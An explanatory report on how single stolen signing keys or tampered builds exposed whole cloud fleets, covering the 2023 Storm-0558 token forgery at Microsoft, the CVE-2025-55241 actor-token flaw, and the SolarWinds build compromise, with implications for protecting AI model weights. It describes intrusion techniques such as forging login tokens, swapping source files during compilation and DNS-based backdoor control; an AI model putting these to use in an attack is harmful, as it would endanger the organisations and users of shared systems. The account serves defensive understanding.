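# Single Signing-Key and Credential Compromises That Exposed Entire Cloud Fleets

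## How one secret comes to control many machines

A cloud service runs software for many customers on machines that one company owns and manages. Each customer has a tenant, a separate environment with its own users, files and settings. The barriers between tenants are mostly software, which decides whom to admit by checking secrets such as passwords, cryptographic keys, and statements that computers sign with those keys. A stolen secret ordinarily opens one account or one company's systems. In several large intrusions since 2020, however, one stolen secret or one tampered piece of software opened many separate environments at once because they all depended on it.

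The plainest cases involve the signed login, which most large organisations now use and few of their staff ever notice.

### One login, step by step

Suppose an employee opens a work inbox in a browser. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides this kind of exchange into six steps, which for email are roughly as follows.

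1. The browser asks the mail service for the inbox.
2. The mail service keeps no passwords of its own. It sends the browser to the identity provider, a system that checks users on behalf of many services.
3. The identity provider looks up the rules for the mail service and asks for proof of identity, say a password and a code from a phone.
4. The employee supplies both, and the identity provider issues a token, a signed statement of who this is.
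5. The browser passes the token to the mail service, which verifies it and applies its own access rules.
6. The mail service opens the inbox.

The token is a short piece of text. The NIST draft requires it to identify the issuer, the user and the service meant to accept it, and to include its time of issue, its validity period, the time of the login and its own identifier. A signature covers all of these fields.

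The signature depends on a pair of matching keys. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes a private key, which the signer uses and must keep secret, and a public key, which anyone may have and use to check the signature. To sign a token, the identity provider runs the token's text through a hash function, which condenses it into a short digest, and computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The mail service computes the digest again from the text it received, then tests the digest and signature against the public key. If someone has changed the name in the token on the way, the new digest won't match the signed one and the check fails. The identity provider publishes its public keys at a known web address, and each token carries the identifier of the one to use.

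So a successful check shows that nobody has altered the text and that whoever signed it had the private key. Concluding that the signer was the identity provider also requires assuming that nobody else has the key.

Suppose an intruder has copied the signing key. The intruder writes a token in the usual form with any user's name and a current time, computes the digest and signs it. At step 5 the mail service does the same arithmetic as before and gets the same answer, because the answer depends only on the text and the keys. Steps 2 to 4 never take place, so the intruder needs neither a password nor the code on the employee's phone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official inquiry into one such theft, says that an adversary with a valid signing key "can grant itself permission" to anything in that key's domain.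 Galluzzo said in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that attacks become much harder to detect and deal with once a signing key is stolen, because the forged tokens look legitimate.

A stolen token gives an intruder less access than a stolen signing key. Most tokens of this kind are bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define as tokens that any holder can use just as any other holder can, without proving possession of a key. A thief can therefore use one stolen from a browser. But that token covers only one user and the services it names, and it expires; Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a lifetime of no more than an hour. With the signing key, the intruder picks the user and sets the expiry time, and can go on making tokens until the services stop accepting the key.

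The mail service could catch the forgery by checking with the identity provider that it had issued the token, and some systems work this way. NIST calls them stateful, because a central server keeps a record of every live session and each application queries it. In a stateless system the token carries everything the service needs, so the service does not contact the identity provider. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe the stateful design as generally more secure, since the operator can revoke a session centrally, but they also explain why large operators have often chosen the stateless one. A central record has historically been a bottleneck for big decentralised systems, is poorly suited to automated traffic between programs, and typically does not work where one organisation's service must accept another's logins. Operators that choose stateless tokens for scale therefore lose this way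 of detecting forgeries, and many run a mixture of the two designs.

### Why operators share secrets at all

Public-key signing reduces the number of secret keys an organisation needs. In the other main arrangement, which uses symmetric keys, the issuer and the service share a secret key, and good practice requires a different one for each pairing of issuer and service. An organisation with 5 token issuers and 200 services would have to create, store and replace 1,000 secret keys, compared with five under public-key signing. Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally advise against the symmetric arrangement because it complicates key replacement and hampers growth, but they acknowledge one advantage, which is that a stolen key compromises only one pairing. In this example, a stolen private key would give an attacker access to all 200 services.

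A cloud provider can give each tenant its own signing key, but using one key for all of them leaves less to manage. Operators sometimes copy the same key to several systems to spread the load or keep running if one fails, and each copy is another place to steal it from.

Organisations also concentrate access because it makes administration easier. With one identity provider, an administrator can close a departing employee's account in one place and require a second login factor for every application at once. This makes the identity provider the most valuable target in the organisation, but the likely alternative is dozens of applications with their own password lists, some of them badly kept.

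The case for uniform software is even stronger, because it is usually both more secure and more economical. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had used a variety of software libraries to check tokens in different systems, which made correct checking harder to enforce and the eventual repair more complex. It recommended that each cloud provider use the same libraries across all its services. This seems right, although a fault in the shared library would then affect every service at once. Still, splitting systems up is not a general remedy, because someone has to get each extra variant right.

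### Four kinds of shared dependency

An identity signing key is the most direct example of a secret that many environments depend on. In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen key to read the email of senior US officials.

A build and update pipeline automatically turns source code into released software and delivers it to customers. The customers share a program more than a secret, although pipelines often hold signing keys and passwords too. An attacker who alters the program before release gains a foothold with every customer that installs it. Intruders did this with the software of SolarWinds, a vendor of network-management tools, in an operation discovered in December 2020.

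Some tools and vendors hold, or can read, the credentials of many customers. A company that guards its own passwords well may still give some of them to an outside service that needs them to do its job. In 2021, intruders altered a script from Codecov, a tool that measures how thoroughly developers have tested their code, and collected credentials from its customers' build systems.

The fourth dependency is in the hardware. A hardware root of trust is a key that a chip maker either places in its processors or keeps itself to vouch for them. It lets a machine produce an attestation, a signed report of the software it is running, which other systems can require before sending the machine secrets. An attestation works like a login token, with a chip in place of the employee. An intruder who extracts the key or breaks the signature scheme can make a machine they control pass for a trustworthy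 one.

### Reach, use and a hundred doors

A stolen secret's reach is everything it could open, and its use is what the intruder did open. News accounts tend to conflate the two. In the Microsoft case, the intruder opened the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the stolen key could have opened essentially any account in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

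An intruder's time, interests and wish to stay unnoticed limit how much they use a stolen secret, so a short list of victims is weak evidence that the secret gave little access. The secret's full reach is also hard to work out, because it depends on every service that accepts the secret, including any that accept it by mistake, and the owner may not have a full list.

A secret's reach becomes dangerous when it covers many sites. A building with 100 locked doors can illustrate this. In one version, every door has its own lock, and a thief has a 1 per cent chance each year of getting any particular key, independently of the others. In the other, a single master key opens all 100 doors, and the thief has a 1 per cent chance each year of getting it.

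| In one year | 100 different locks | One master key |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of doors opened | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one door opens | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 doors open | practically zero | 1% |

The average loss is the same whether a building has different locks or one master key. With different locks, failures are independent, so the owner should expect frequent small losses. With a master key, either every lock fails at once or none does, so years without a loss don't rule out losing the whole building next year. This is common-mode exposure, the risk that one event compromises many sites together because they depend on the same secret, software or administrator. Separate keys alone do not remove it, because if all the locks share a fault, anyone who learns it can open them all.

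Which version is better depends on what is behind the doors. If each room holds a different customer's letters, the master key makes possible a disaster that separate locks all but rule out. If every room holds a copy of the same document, the thief needs to open only one door, so the relevant row of the table is the middle one, where the master key does far better, at 1 per cent against 63. This comparison overstates the master key's advantage, however, because real operators can seldom swap one kind of risk for the other. Each door keeps its own weaknesses, and the master key adds another way in. How much risk it adds depends on how easy the individual doors already were to open.

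### A fleet in which every room holds the same thing

An AI model consists of learned numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. To answer requests, an operator loads the weights onto servers with specialised chips. Each running copy with a full set of weights is called a replica, and it may need several chips. *SageServe* (2025), a study of model serving in cloud data centres, gives nine Nvidia H100 processors for a GPT-3 model and four for a Llama 3 model. Because a single replica can handle only so much traffic, operators run many and use software to assign each request to one of them. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes this as multi-replica serving. All the servers that run the same service under common management, wherever they are, make up a fleet.

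Operators spread these fleets out deliberately. *SkyWalker* (2025) gives two reasons for placing replicas in several regions of the world: users get faster answers, and a chip shortage in one region does less harm. *HACO* (2026) documents that Amazon's Bedrock platform can route a customer's request to commercial data-centre regions worldwide. The software, however, can be very uniform. As of September 2026, Alibaba uses one serving engine, described in *RTP-LLM* (2026), for about 100 models and 6,337 business units across multiple clusters of machines. Machines can also share a mechanism for delivering the weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that serves a model while it is still in training, in which servers pull each new version of the weights from the trainer's memory and relay it to one another.

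Model weights are a convenient target for a thief. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way of hiding weights in a chip's memory, points out that models are served on rented chips and in shared data centres, and that their weights stay unchanged over millions of requests. A copy from any machine in the fleet is equally useful, and a competitor could run or adapt it at negligible cost. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, whereas an email thief has to choose among mailboxes and keep coming back for new mail. The difference between how much a stolen secret can reach and how much the thief actually uses it therefore matters less for weights.

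The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Evidence about what happens when one secret compromises a whole fleet therefore has to come from clouds that held email, source code and customer records. For servers that run AI models, the questions are how much a secret shared across the fleet adds to the chance that someone copies the weights, and which defences that would have contained the earlier thefts still help when every machine holds the same weights.

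## A stolen identity signing key: Microsoft, 2023

The 2023 theft at Microsoft has one of the fullest public records of any theft from a shared cloud. In May and June of that year, Storm-0558, a group that Microsoft says is based in China, forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used them to read mail in Exchange Online. The Cyber Safety Review Board questioned 20 organisations, including Microsoft and several of its competitors, and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

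The group could read State Department mailboxes only because of two faults. Microsoft still accepted a key it had meant to retire, and its mail service accepted that key for accounts the key was never meant to cover. If Microsoft had retired the key on time, the stolen copy would have been useless. Proper checks by the mail service would have protected the State Department's mailboxes but not personal ones.

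Storm-0558's interest in keys predated the Microsoft intrusion. According to the Board, the group has been active since about 2000, and Google's analysts connected at least one entity linked to the group with two earlier operations: Operation Aurora, which hit Google and more than two dozen other companies in 2009, and the 2011 theft from the security company RSA of secret keys behind its SecurID login codes, which tens of millions of people used. The Aurora intruders wanted to know where companies kept the source code for account login, which engineers worked on it, and how the companies managed the keys that sign login cookies. The other major cloud providers had since redesigned their identity systems with such thefts in mind, but the Board found that Microsoft had not given this enough priority.

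### A key kept past its retirement date

Microsoft runs two identity providers. One serves personal accounts, such as those on Outlook.com and Hotmail, and its design is more than 20 years old. The other, Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory), serves companies and governments. Each signs tokens with its own keys, and a key from one system should not work in the other.

Key rotation means replacing keys on a schedule, so that a stolen one stops working. According to the Board, Microsoft gradually automated rotation in the enterprise system and intended to do the same for consumer keys, which staff still replaced infrequently and by hand. In 2021 Microsoft linked a major cloud outage to the manual procedure and stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams how old the active keys were.

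The key that Storm-0558 obtained was due for retirement in March 2021, but Microsoft put this off because of unforeseen difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz later compared archived copies of the lists on which Microsoft publishes its public keys. They noticed that one key, present since at least 2016, had disappeared between 27 June and 5 July 2023. Its digital fingerprint matched the one that Microsoft had released for the stolen key. Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key* gives the certificate's validity period as 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021, so the key was still on the list more than two years after its certificate had expired.

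To retire a signing key, an operator has to stop signing with it and remove its public half from the list of keys that services accept. The removal normally comes later, because tokens already in circulation need time to expire, but when tokens last hours the delay need only be days. Microsoft's systems had stopped signing with the 2016 key, and the company described it as inactive, but they still accepted tokens signed with it, so anyone who held the key could forge tokens that would pass the signature check.

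Microsoft paused manual key rotation after it caused a cloud outage. The pause was defensible at first, but it lasted about two years, and no system reminded staff that it was still in effect. The Board called the decision troubling and judged that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys manually, finished its automatic rotation system, or set alerts for ageing keys.

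### How a consumer key opened enterprise mail

The old key should still have opened only personal mailboxes. It also opened government ones because of a series of small changes over four years, which the Board and Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) both describe.

1. Customers wanted applications that would admit people with either a personal or a work account. In September 2018 Microsoft therefore began publishing the keys of both identity systems together, in one list at a common web address (an "endpoint").
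2. A key's presence on this list no longer showed which accounts it could vouch for, so an application now had to check that as well. Each entry in the list names the issuer the key belongs to, and the application was supposed to compare this with the issuer named in the token. Microsoft explained the requirement in its documentation.
3. Microsoft also supplied software libraries that did the cryptographic part of the work, testing the signature against the public key. It did not update them to compare the issuers.
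4. In 2022 Microsoft's mail systems switched to the common list. Their developers assumed that the libraries did the whole check, and added none of their own.
5. From then on, an intruder could write a token for a government employee's work account and sign it with the consumer key. The mail service looked up the key on the common list, found it, tested the signature and got a match. It then opened the mailbox.

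The signature arithmetic worked correctly throughout, but Microsoft's mail system failed to compare two pieces of text, which would have revealed that a key for personal accounts had signed a statement about a government employee. According to Wiz, this comparison was Microsoft's own extension to OpenID Connect, the standard protocol behind these logins, and each application's owner had to implement it. Microsoft's mail developers missed it, so it is reasonable to suspect that some outside developers did too.

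The mail service could not have made this mistake before 2022. If Storm-0558 took the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, then the key became usable on enterprise mail while the group already had it, because of a change by a team with no reason to think about old consumer keys. A list of everything the key could open, made on the day of the theft, would have been wrong a year later. Microsoft does not know when the group discovered that the key worked on enterprise mail. It told the Board that the group had been researching ways around Microsoft's security measures in test tenants and may have found out by trial and error.

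A flaw in how Outlook renewed tokens made the forgeries more useful. According to Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), the group logged in to Outlook's web service with a forged token, then called a function that issues access tokens for Exchange Online. That function would also issue a new token to anyone who presented one of its earlier ones, so the group could exchange a forgery for a genuine token and keep renewing it. The group's scripts used these tokens to download messages, attachments and whole conversations, and could route the requests through proxy servers. Revoking the signing key would not by itself have invalidated credentials the service had already issued, so Microsoft also had to block renewals and clear stored login data from its other systems.

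### Who lost mail

Storm-0558 opened 503 personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The owners probably had ties to the 22 victim organisations. The Board counts among the victims the US State and Commerce Departments, the House of Representatives, four foreign government bodies, three think tanks, three private companies and four educational institutions. Storm-0558 read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon.

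The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The emails came from ten officials, nine of whom worked on East Asia and the Pacific, according to Lyngaas in *Chinese hackers stole 60,000 emails from senior State Department officials in May*. The timing fits an intelligence operation, since Secretary of State Antony Blinken was about to visit Beijing and some of the targets were preparing the trip.

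The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Its first known access was on 15 May 2023, but the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, because Microsoft's standard retention period for records was 30 days and the customer's report did not reach it until 16 June.

Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and it had difficulty notifying them. Some mistook the warnings for spam and ignored them. Bacon thought an email from Microsoft asking him to change his password looked fraudulent. He changed it without using the link, and learned from the FBI a month later that someone had broken into his account.

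### How the State Department noticed

The State Department found the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid for Microsoft's G5 licence, a government package with a premium audit service. Only customers with that service could see MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Drawing on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access, the department's security staff had used the log to list the applications that normally opened the department's mail and how they behaved. They had also written rules that raised an alert when something departed from this pattern. On 15 June they noticed anomalies, and the next day one of the rules, called "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts.

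The rule worked against forged tokens because it monitored activity after the login, when the intruders' tools opened mail in ways that the department's usual applications did not.

The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal. The staff graded the activity a moderate event but called Microsoft the same day, a Friday, and kept working through a holiday weekend. By 19 June they had confirmed that someone had entered six accounts. Knowing who held the accounts helped, because several of them were supporting Blinken's trip.

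The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later reproduced the intruders' method of extracting mail, using its own tokens, and concluded that they could not have avoided leaving entries in this log. In principle any customer with the log could have caught them, but the Board found that few, if any, of the other victims had bought it, and that few organisations analysed it in detail because it is very large. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that it had been breached. Microsoft first said that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, then later supplied records that dated the first access to 6 June. Commerce could not investigate the earlier period itself, because Microsoft had not collected the detailed log for customers who had not paid for it.

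The department raised the alert a month after the first known access. That was soon enough to protect later email, but a similar delay would probably be too long to protect model weights.

### What Microsoft looked for first

Microsoft first assumed that intruders had stolen genuine tokens, probably with malware on customers' devices. This was a more ordinary attack than forging tokens, though intruders had forged login tokens in the SolarWinds campaign of 2020. On Microsoft's initial advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, but found no support for the theory.

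Microsoft's analysts noticed that login data in Exchange Online did not match any token in the Azure Active Directory logs. They first considered that someone had stolen an enterprise signing key, but on closer study found that the signatures came from a consumer key. Because no Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key, the analysts could search the logs for such signatures and identify the intruder's activity with high confidence.

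In effect, the analysts had compared the tokens in use with those Microsoft had issued. A stateful system makes that comparison at every login. Microsoft had the records to do the same but did not do so until a customer complained.

The Board's dates for what followed conflict. It says that Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June and discovered on 26 June that the group was using tokens signed with it. Microsoft could hardly have revoked the key because of forgeries it had not yet found, and the Board gives no other reason for revoking it.

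The Board cites Microsoft's July 2023 post for the 24 June date, but the copy now online gives a different sequence. According to that copy, Outlook's web service stopped accepting the renewable tokens on 26 June, and Microsoft blocked tokens signed with the stolen key there on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June, and blocked its use for all affected consumer customers on 3 July. The archived list that Wiz examined still contained the key on 27 June. Microsoft's later dates therefore look better supported, although the company could have blocked the key in some systems before removing it from the public list. The later dates also fit the Board's figure of at least six weeks of access slightly better, since six weeks from 15 May is 26 June.

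### How the key got out

Nobody outside the group is known to have established how it obtained the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography and an insider who had copied the key when Microsoft created it. For each one, teams tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could not happen the same way again, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft told the Board that this work was still going on.

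In public, Microsoft had by then already given an answer. On 6 September 2023 Microsoft announced that its technical investigation had finished, and set out this chain of events:

1. In April 2021 the system that signed consumer tokens crashed and left a crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory for engineers to study.
2. Crash dumps are supposed to leave out keys. Because of a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events, this one contained the signing key.
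3. Staff who believed that the dump held no secrets moved it from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which is connected to the internet. Software that scans for stray credentials missed the key.
4. Storm-0558 then took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

Microsoft had no logs of the theft itself, because it had not kept them that long, and it called this the most probable route.

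The Board traces the compromise of the engineer's account to Affirmed Networks, a maker of 5G networking technology that Microsoft bought in April 2020. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised an Affirmed engineer's device before the purchase. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the device joined its network. The group captured a login token from the device and replayed it to pose as the engineer. Between April and August 2021, the group was inside the corporate network, looking for documents about identity systems and the management of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

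The group was therefore in the right company at about the right time, looking for the right kind of thing, but there is no evidence that the key was there. On 12 March 2024 Microsoft corrected its September account, saying it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It said the race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump could contain the key. It also explained that when it had called moving the dump consistent with its standard process, it had meant only that its rules at the time did not forbid the move.

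Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let key material leave the secure environment, and that the group had reached it in a debugging environment through the engineer's account. But the Board reports that Microsoft no longer considered the crash dump more likely than other explanations. Both statements could be true if the key left in some other file, but there is no evidence of that either.

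Microsoft realised soon after publishing the September account that parts of it were wrong, and it told the Board so in November 2023. It had described the errors as "not material", but it corrected the public version four months later, after repeated questions from the Board. The Board disagreed that the errors were immaterial, and its reasoning is persuasive. A customer who believes Microsoft has found and closed the leak will judge the remaining risk differently from one who knows that nobody has found it. Even before the correction, Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* (2023) praised Microsoft for publishing so much but said the account raised as many questions as it answered.

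The Board also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. Microsoft revoked all the consumer signing keys that were valid at the time and issued new ones from systems it considered safer. The group then tried and failed to make new tokens with the old key, and turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. Intruders with another working key would probably not have resorted to phishing, which suggests that the group had no usable key left in the summer of 2023. This doesn't show how the group got the 2016 key or whether keys could still be stolen the same way.

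### What else the key could have opened

The key could access essentially every Exchange Online mailbox, according to the Board, but Storm-0558 accessed only a small fraction of them. Microsoft believes the group deliberately limited its access, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of discovery. The Board adds that the group seems to have prioritized valuable and urgent targets.

A public dispute arose over whether the key also opened services other than mail. Microsoft said at first that the forgeries were known to have affected only Outlook.com and Exchange Online. In July 2023 Wiz argued, based on Microsoft's documentation and key lists, that the key could have opened far more, because any application that used the same published lists would have accepted it. Wiz's conclusions differ by type of application.

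| Who can log in to the application | Would it have accepted a token signed with the stolen key? |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Yes. This covers many of Microsoft's own services and outside sites with a "Login with Microsoft" button |
| Personal and work accounts | Yes for personal accounts. For work accounts too, if the developer had left out the issuer check |
| Work accounts from many organisations | Only if the developer had wrongly used the common key list |
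| Work accounts from one organisation | No |

Wiz considered applications on the older version 1.0 of Microsoft's protocol safe because they did not use the stolen key. It named SharePoint, Teams and OneDrive among the Microsoft applications for which the group could have forged tokens. It estimated that millions of applications were potentially vulnerable but gave no detailed count.

The Record's *Microsoft disputes report that Chinese hackers could have accessed suite of programs* includes two responses from Microsoft. A spokesperson first called many of Wiz's claims "speculative and not evidence-based". After Wiz answered that Microsoft's security response team had reviewed and validated the post before publication, Microsoft sent a second statement calling the scenarios hypothetical and saying it had not observed them "in the wild". In CyberScoop's *Microsoft downplays damaging report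 on Chinese hacking its own engineers vetted*, Shir Tamari, who wrote Wiz's analysis, recalled that Microsoft's engineers had corrected his work and eventually approved all of it. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, called the analysis unimpeachable.

Much of the disagreement arose because Wiz was describing what the key could do, while Microsoft's second statement concerned what the group had done with it. Wiz appears to have been right about the key's reach. The Board later reported that the group could have used the key on other Microsoft applications and on outside ones, some of which accepted it by design and some of which failed to check tokens properly. No one, including Wiz, has produced evidence that the group went beyond mail.

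The lack of evidence of wider access is meaningful for Microsoft's own services but means very little for other companies' applications. Within its own services, Microsoft could search for signatures by a key that no legitimate system was still using, and it expressed confidence that the group had accessed only Exchange Online. But the group could make a token on its own computer and present it directly to an outside application, so Microsoft would not necessarily have a record of either step. The application's owner would have had to log which key signed each token, and Wiz found that most applications did not keep such detail. Williams doubted that either the developers or Microsoft had the logs.

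Microsoft could remove the stolen key from its central list in a single action, but many applications save a local copy of the list instead of fetching it for each login. Any of them could have kept accepting the key until it refreshed its copy, which Microsoft advised doing at least once a day. An intruder who had already used a forged token to get into an application could also have created new access there that no longer depended on the key.

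### Crossing tenants without a stolen key

In 2023 the intruders needed both the key and a service that failed to check it properly. Two years later the Dutch security researcher Dirk-Jan Mollema found a flaw, CVE-2025-55241, in which faulty checking alone would have been enough. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes how he could have entered almost any tenant on Entra ID, the same enterprise identity system, from his own test tenant.

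It involved actor tokens, an undocumented mechanism that Microsoft's services use to communicate with one another on a user's behalf. When the mail service Exchange needs to do this, it requests an actor token from Microsoft. The actor token is signed, names the tenant it belongs to and lasts 24 hours. Exchange then places it inside another token that names the user. This outer token is unsigned, so anyone who holds an actor token can create a new outer token for any user without contacting Entra ID again.

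The receiving service must check that the tenant named in the unsigned wrapper matches the one in the signed token inside. Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing users and settings in Entra ID, did not check this. Mollema discovered the flaw while preparing a conference talk. He changed the tenant in a wrapper and expected a refusal, but got an error that the user did not exist in the other tenant, which meant the interface had accepted the token. When he entered the internal number of a real user there, the interface returned that tenant's data. He could also pose as a global administrator, an account with control over everything in a tenant.

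An attacker needed only the target tenant's identifier, which is public, and a user's internal number, which was not. Microsoft had assigned these numbers in sequence, and Mollema estimated that an attacker could guess a valid one in minutes to hours. Guest accounts offered a quicker way. When a company invites an outsider as a guest, its tenant stores the guest's number, so an attacker in one tenant could read its guests' numbers, use them to enter the guests' home tenants, and repeat the process there. The attacker would have reached Microsoft's own tenant early, since its consultants are often guests of customers. Mollema thought that an attacker could have collected within minutes what was needed to enter most of the world's tenants. He tested the individual steps only in his own tenants, so the speed is an estimate.

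MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives the flaw a severity score of 10, the highest possible. Mollema reported it on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide three days later. In August, Microsoft also stopped customers' applications from obtaining actor tokens for Azure AD Graph. Tom Gallagher, a vice president at Microsoft's Security Response Center, told The Stack (2025) that the company had found "no evidence of abuse".

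Given that finding, it is fairly unlikely that anyone used the flaw to take over tenants on a large scale, but it is harder to rule out that someone quietly read user lists and security settings. Neither issuing an actor token nor reading data through Azure AD Graph left a record that customers could see. Microsoft relied on its internal telemetry, and it has not said publicly how much of this reading the telemetry would have captured. An intruder who changed something, such as by creating a new administrator, would usually have left an unusual entry in the victim's audit log, with the impersonated administrator's login name next to the display name of Exchange. Mollema published a search for such entries.

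Since Microsoft's signing key never left its control, neither rotating it nor locking it in special hardware would have helped. Separate signing keys probably would have, like those used in the national clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments. Mollema could not test those clouds, but he thought it unlikely that a token from the public cloud would have worked there. Azure AD Graph might still not have compared the tenants, but a token signed with the public cloud's key would have failed the signature check first.

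## A compromised software build: SolarWinds, 2020

Intruders broke into SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and altered a product while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the result with its genuine certificate and offered it to customers in routine updates. The intruders therefore didn't need a stolen key, whereas Storm-0558 did because it had to make the signatures itself. In April 2021 the US government attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

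The product, Orion, monitors computer networks. A customer installs it on one of its own servers and gives it accounts on the equipment it monitors. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector*, the main official advisory on the case, says that administrators commonly give Orion broad privileges. An intruder who controls the Orion server therefore starts with much of an administrator's access.

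Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds released several updates that intruders had altered, and thousands of organisations downloaded them. The intruders then chose a small number of these organisations and worked through each network by hand, in some cases stealing the organisation's key for signing logins.

### One file, swapped during compilation

Software companies keep source code in a central repository. A build server fetches the code, compiles it into the program that customers run, and prepares the release. At SolarWinds, the intruders attacked the build server and did not tamper with the repository.

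The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in *Cybersecurity* (2022), citing SolarWinds' chief executive, that the intruders gained access as early as January 2019. This is consistent with SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* (May 2021), according to which they used stolen credentials to study the company's development systems and email for at least nine months before they tried to tamper with the software. In October 2019 they inserted test code into an Orion release to see whether the method worked. They inserted the real tool in February 2020.

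Incident responders from the security company CrowdStrike recovered this tool from a build server and named it SUNSPOT. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes what it did.

1. A scheduled task started SUNSPOT each time the server booted. Once a second, SUNSPOT searched the running programs for MsBuild, Microsoft's tool for compiling software.
2. When it found MsBuild, it read from the program's memory which project was being compiled, and ignored everything except Orion.
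3. It checked one source file, InventoryManager.cs, against a stored hash. If the file was not the version the intruders had planned for, SUNSPOT left it alone.
4. If the hash matched, SUNSPOT saved a copy of the file and put the intruders' version in its place before the compiler read it.
5. Once MsBuild had finished, SUNSPOT restored the original and deleted the copy.

The hash check in step 3 reduced the chance of a failed build, which would have led developers to investigate. The intruders also wrapped their code in instructions that suppressed compiler warnings, to keep anything unusual out of the build log, and they added a way to stop SUNSPOT without interrupting a swap halfway.

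The altered file was therefore on the server only while a build was running. A SolarWinds developer who reviewed the source code in the repository, before or after a release, would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds searched more than 70 of its other products and did not find the malicious code. It never established how the intruders first got in, but listed three likely ways: an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee.

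### What the signature proved

SolarWinds signed the finished file in the usual way. *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the public disclosure of the attack by the security company FireEye, dates the signature on one altered file to 24 March 2020. A customer's computer would have found the signature valid, because SolarWinds had signed the file and nobody had changed it since. The intruders had altered the file before SolarWinds signed it, and a signature cannot reveal earlier changes.

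Better care of the signing key would not have helped, since SolarWinds controlled the key and used it normally. SolarWinds nevertheless revoked and replaced the certificate in 2021, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. Revoking a code-signing certificate also withdraws trust from sound releases signed with it.

Customers who promptly installed Orion updates in the spring of 2020 were worse off than those who did not. Even so, CISA later told organizations running Orion to install new updates within 48 hours of release. That is probably good advice, because intruders exploit known flaws in old software far more often than they tamper with updates.

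### How the intruders chose their victims

The altered updates contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to control the machine, which FireEye called SUNBURST. After installation it did nothing for 12 to 14 days, then checked that the computer belonged to an organisation's network and looked for security and analysis tools. If it found a tool on its list, it stopped and tried again later.

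The intruders made this selection through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses. SUNBURST generated a name ending in avsvmcloud.com and looked it up. The first part of the name contained an identifier for the machine and, in encoded form, the name of the victim's internal network. The intruders ran the servers that answered for this domain, so they could see from each lookup which organisation had installed their code. They could answer with an address that made SUNBURST shut down permanently, or with the name of a second server that would send it commands.

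From there the intruders worked manually. FireEye found that they often set up separate servers for each intrusion, gave them names copied from the victim's own machines, and connected from addresses in the victim's country. Once they could log in as ordinary users, they routinely removed the backdoor.

Every copy of SUNBURST depended on one domain, avsvmcloud.com, so defenders could disable them together. By 15 December 2020, Microsoft and other companies had taken control of the domain and made it return an address that shut down every copy still waiting for instructions. CISA warned that this step would not remove intruders who had already moved on to another server.

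### From 18,000 downloads to about 100 victims

Krebs on Security (2020) reported the first figures, from a filing SolarWinds made to the US financial regulator the day after the disclosure. About 33,000 of the company's more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and fewer than 18,000 might have installed an altered version. The 18,000 figure is a count of customers who downloaded an affected release, but many news reports then presented it as a count of victims.

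SolarWinds later explained why most customers who downloaded an altered version were never in danger of a second-stage attack. Some never installed it, and others installed it on a server with no internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact the intruders. Among the rest, a sample of DNS records indicated that only a very small proportion had exchanged messages with the intruders' second set of servers. The company estimated from this that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST.

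Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser responsible for cyber security, said that nine federal agencies and about 100 companies had been compromised, and that investigators might find more (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor*, 2021).

| | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
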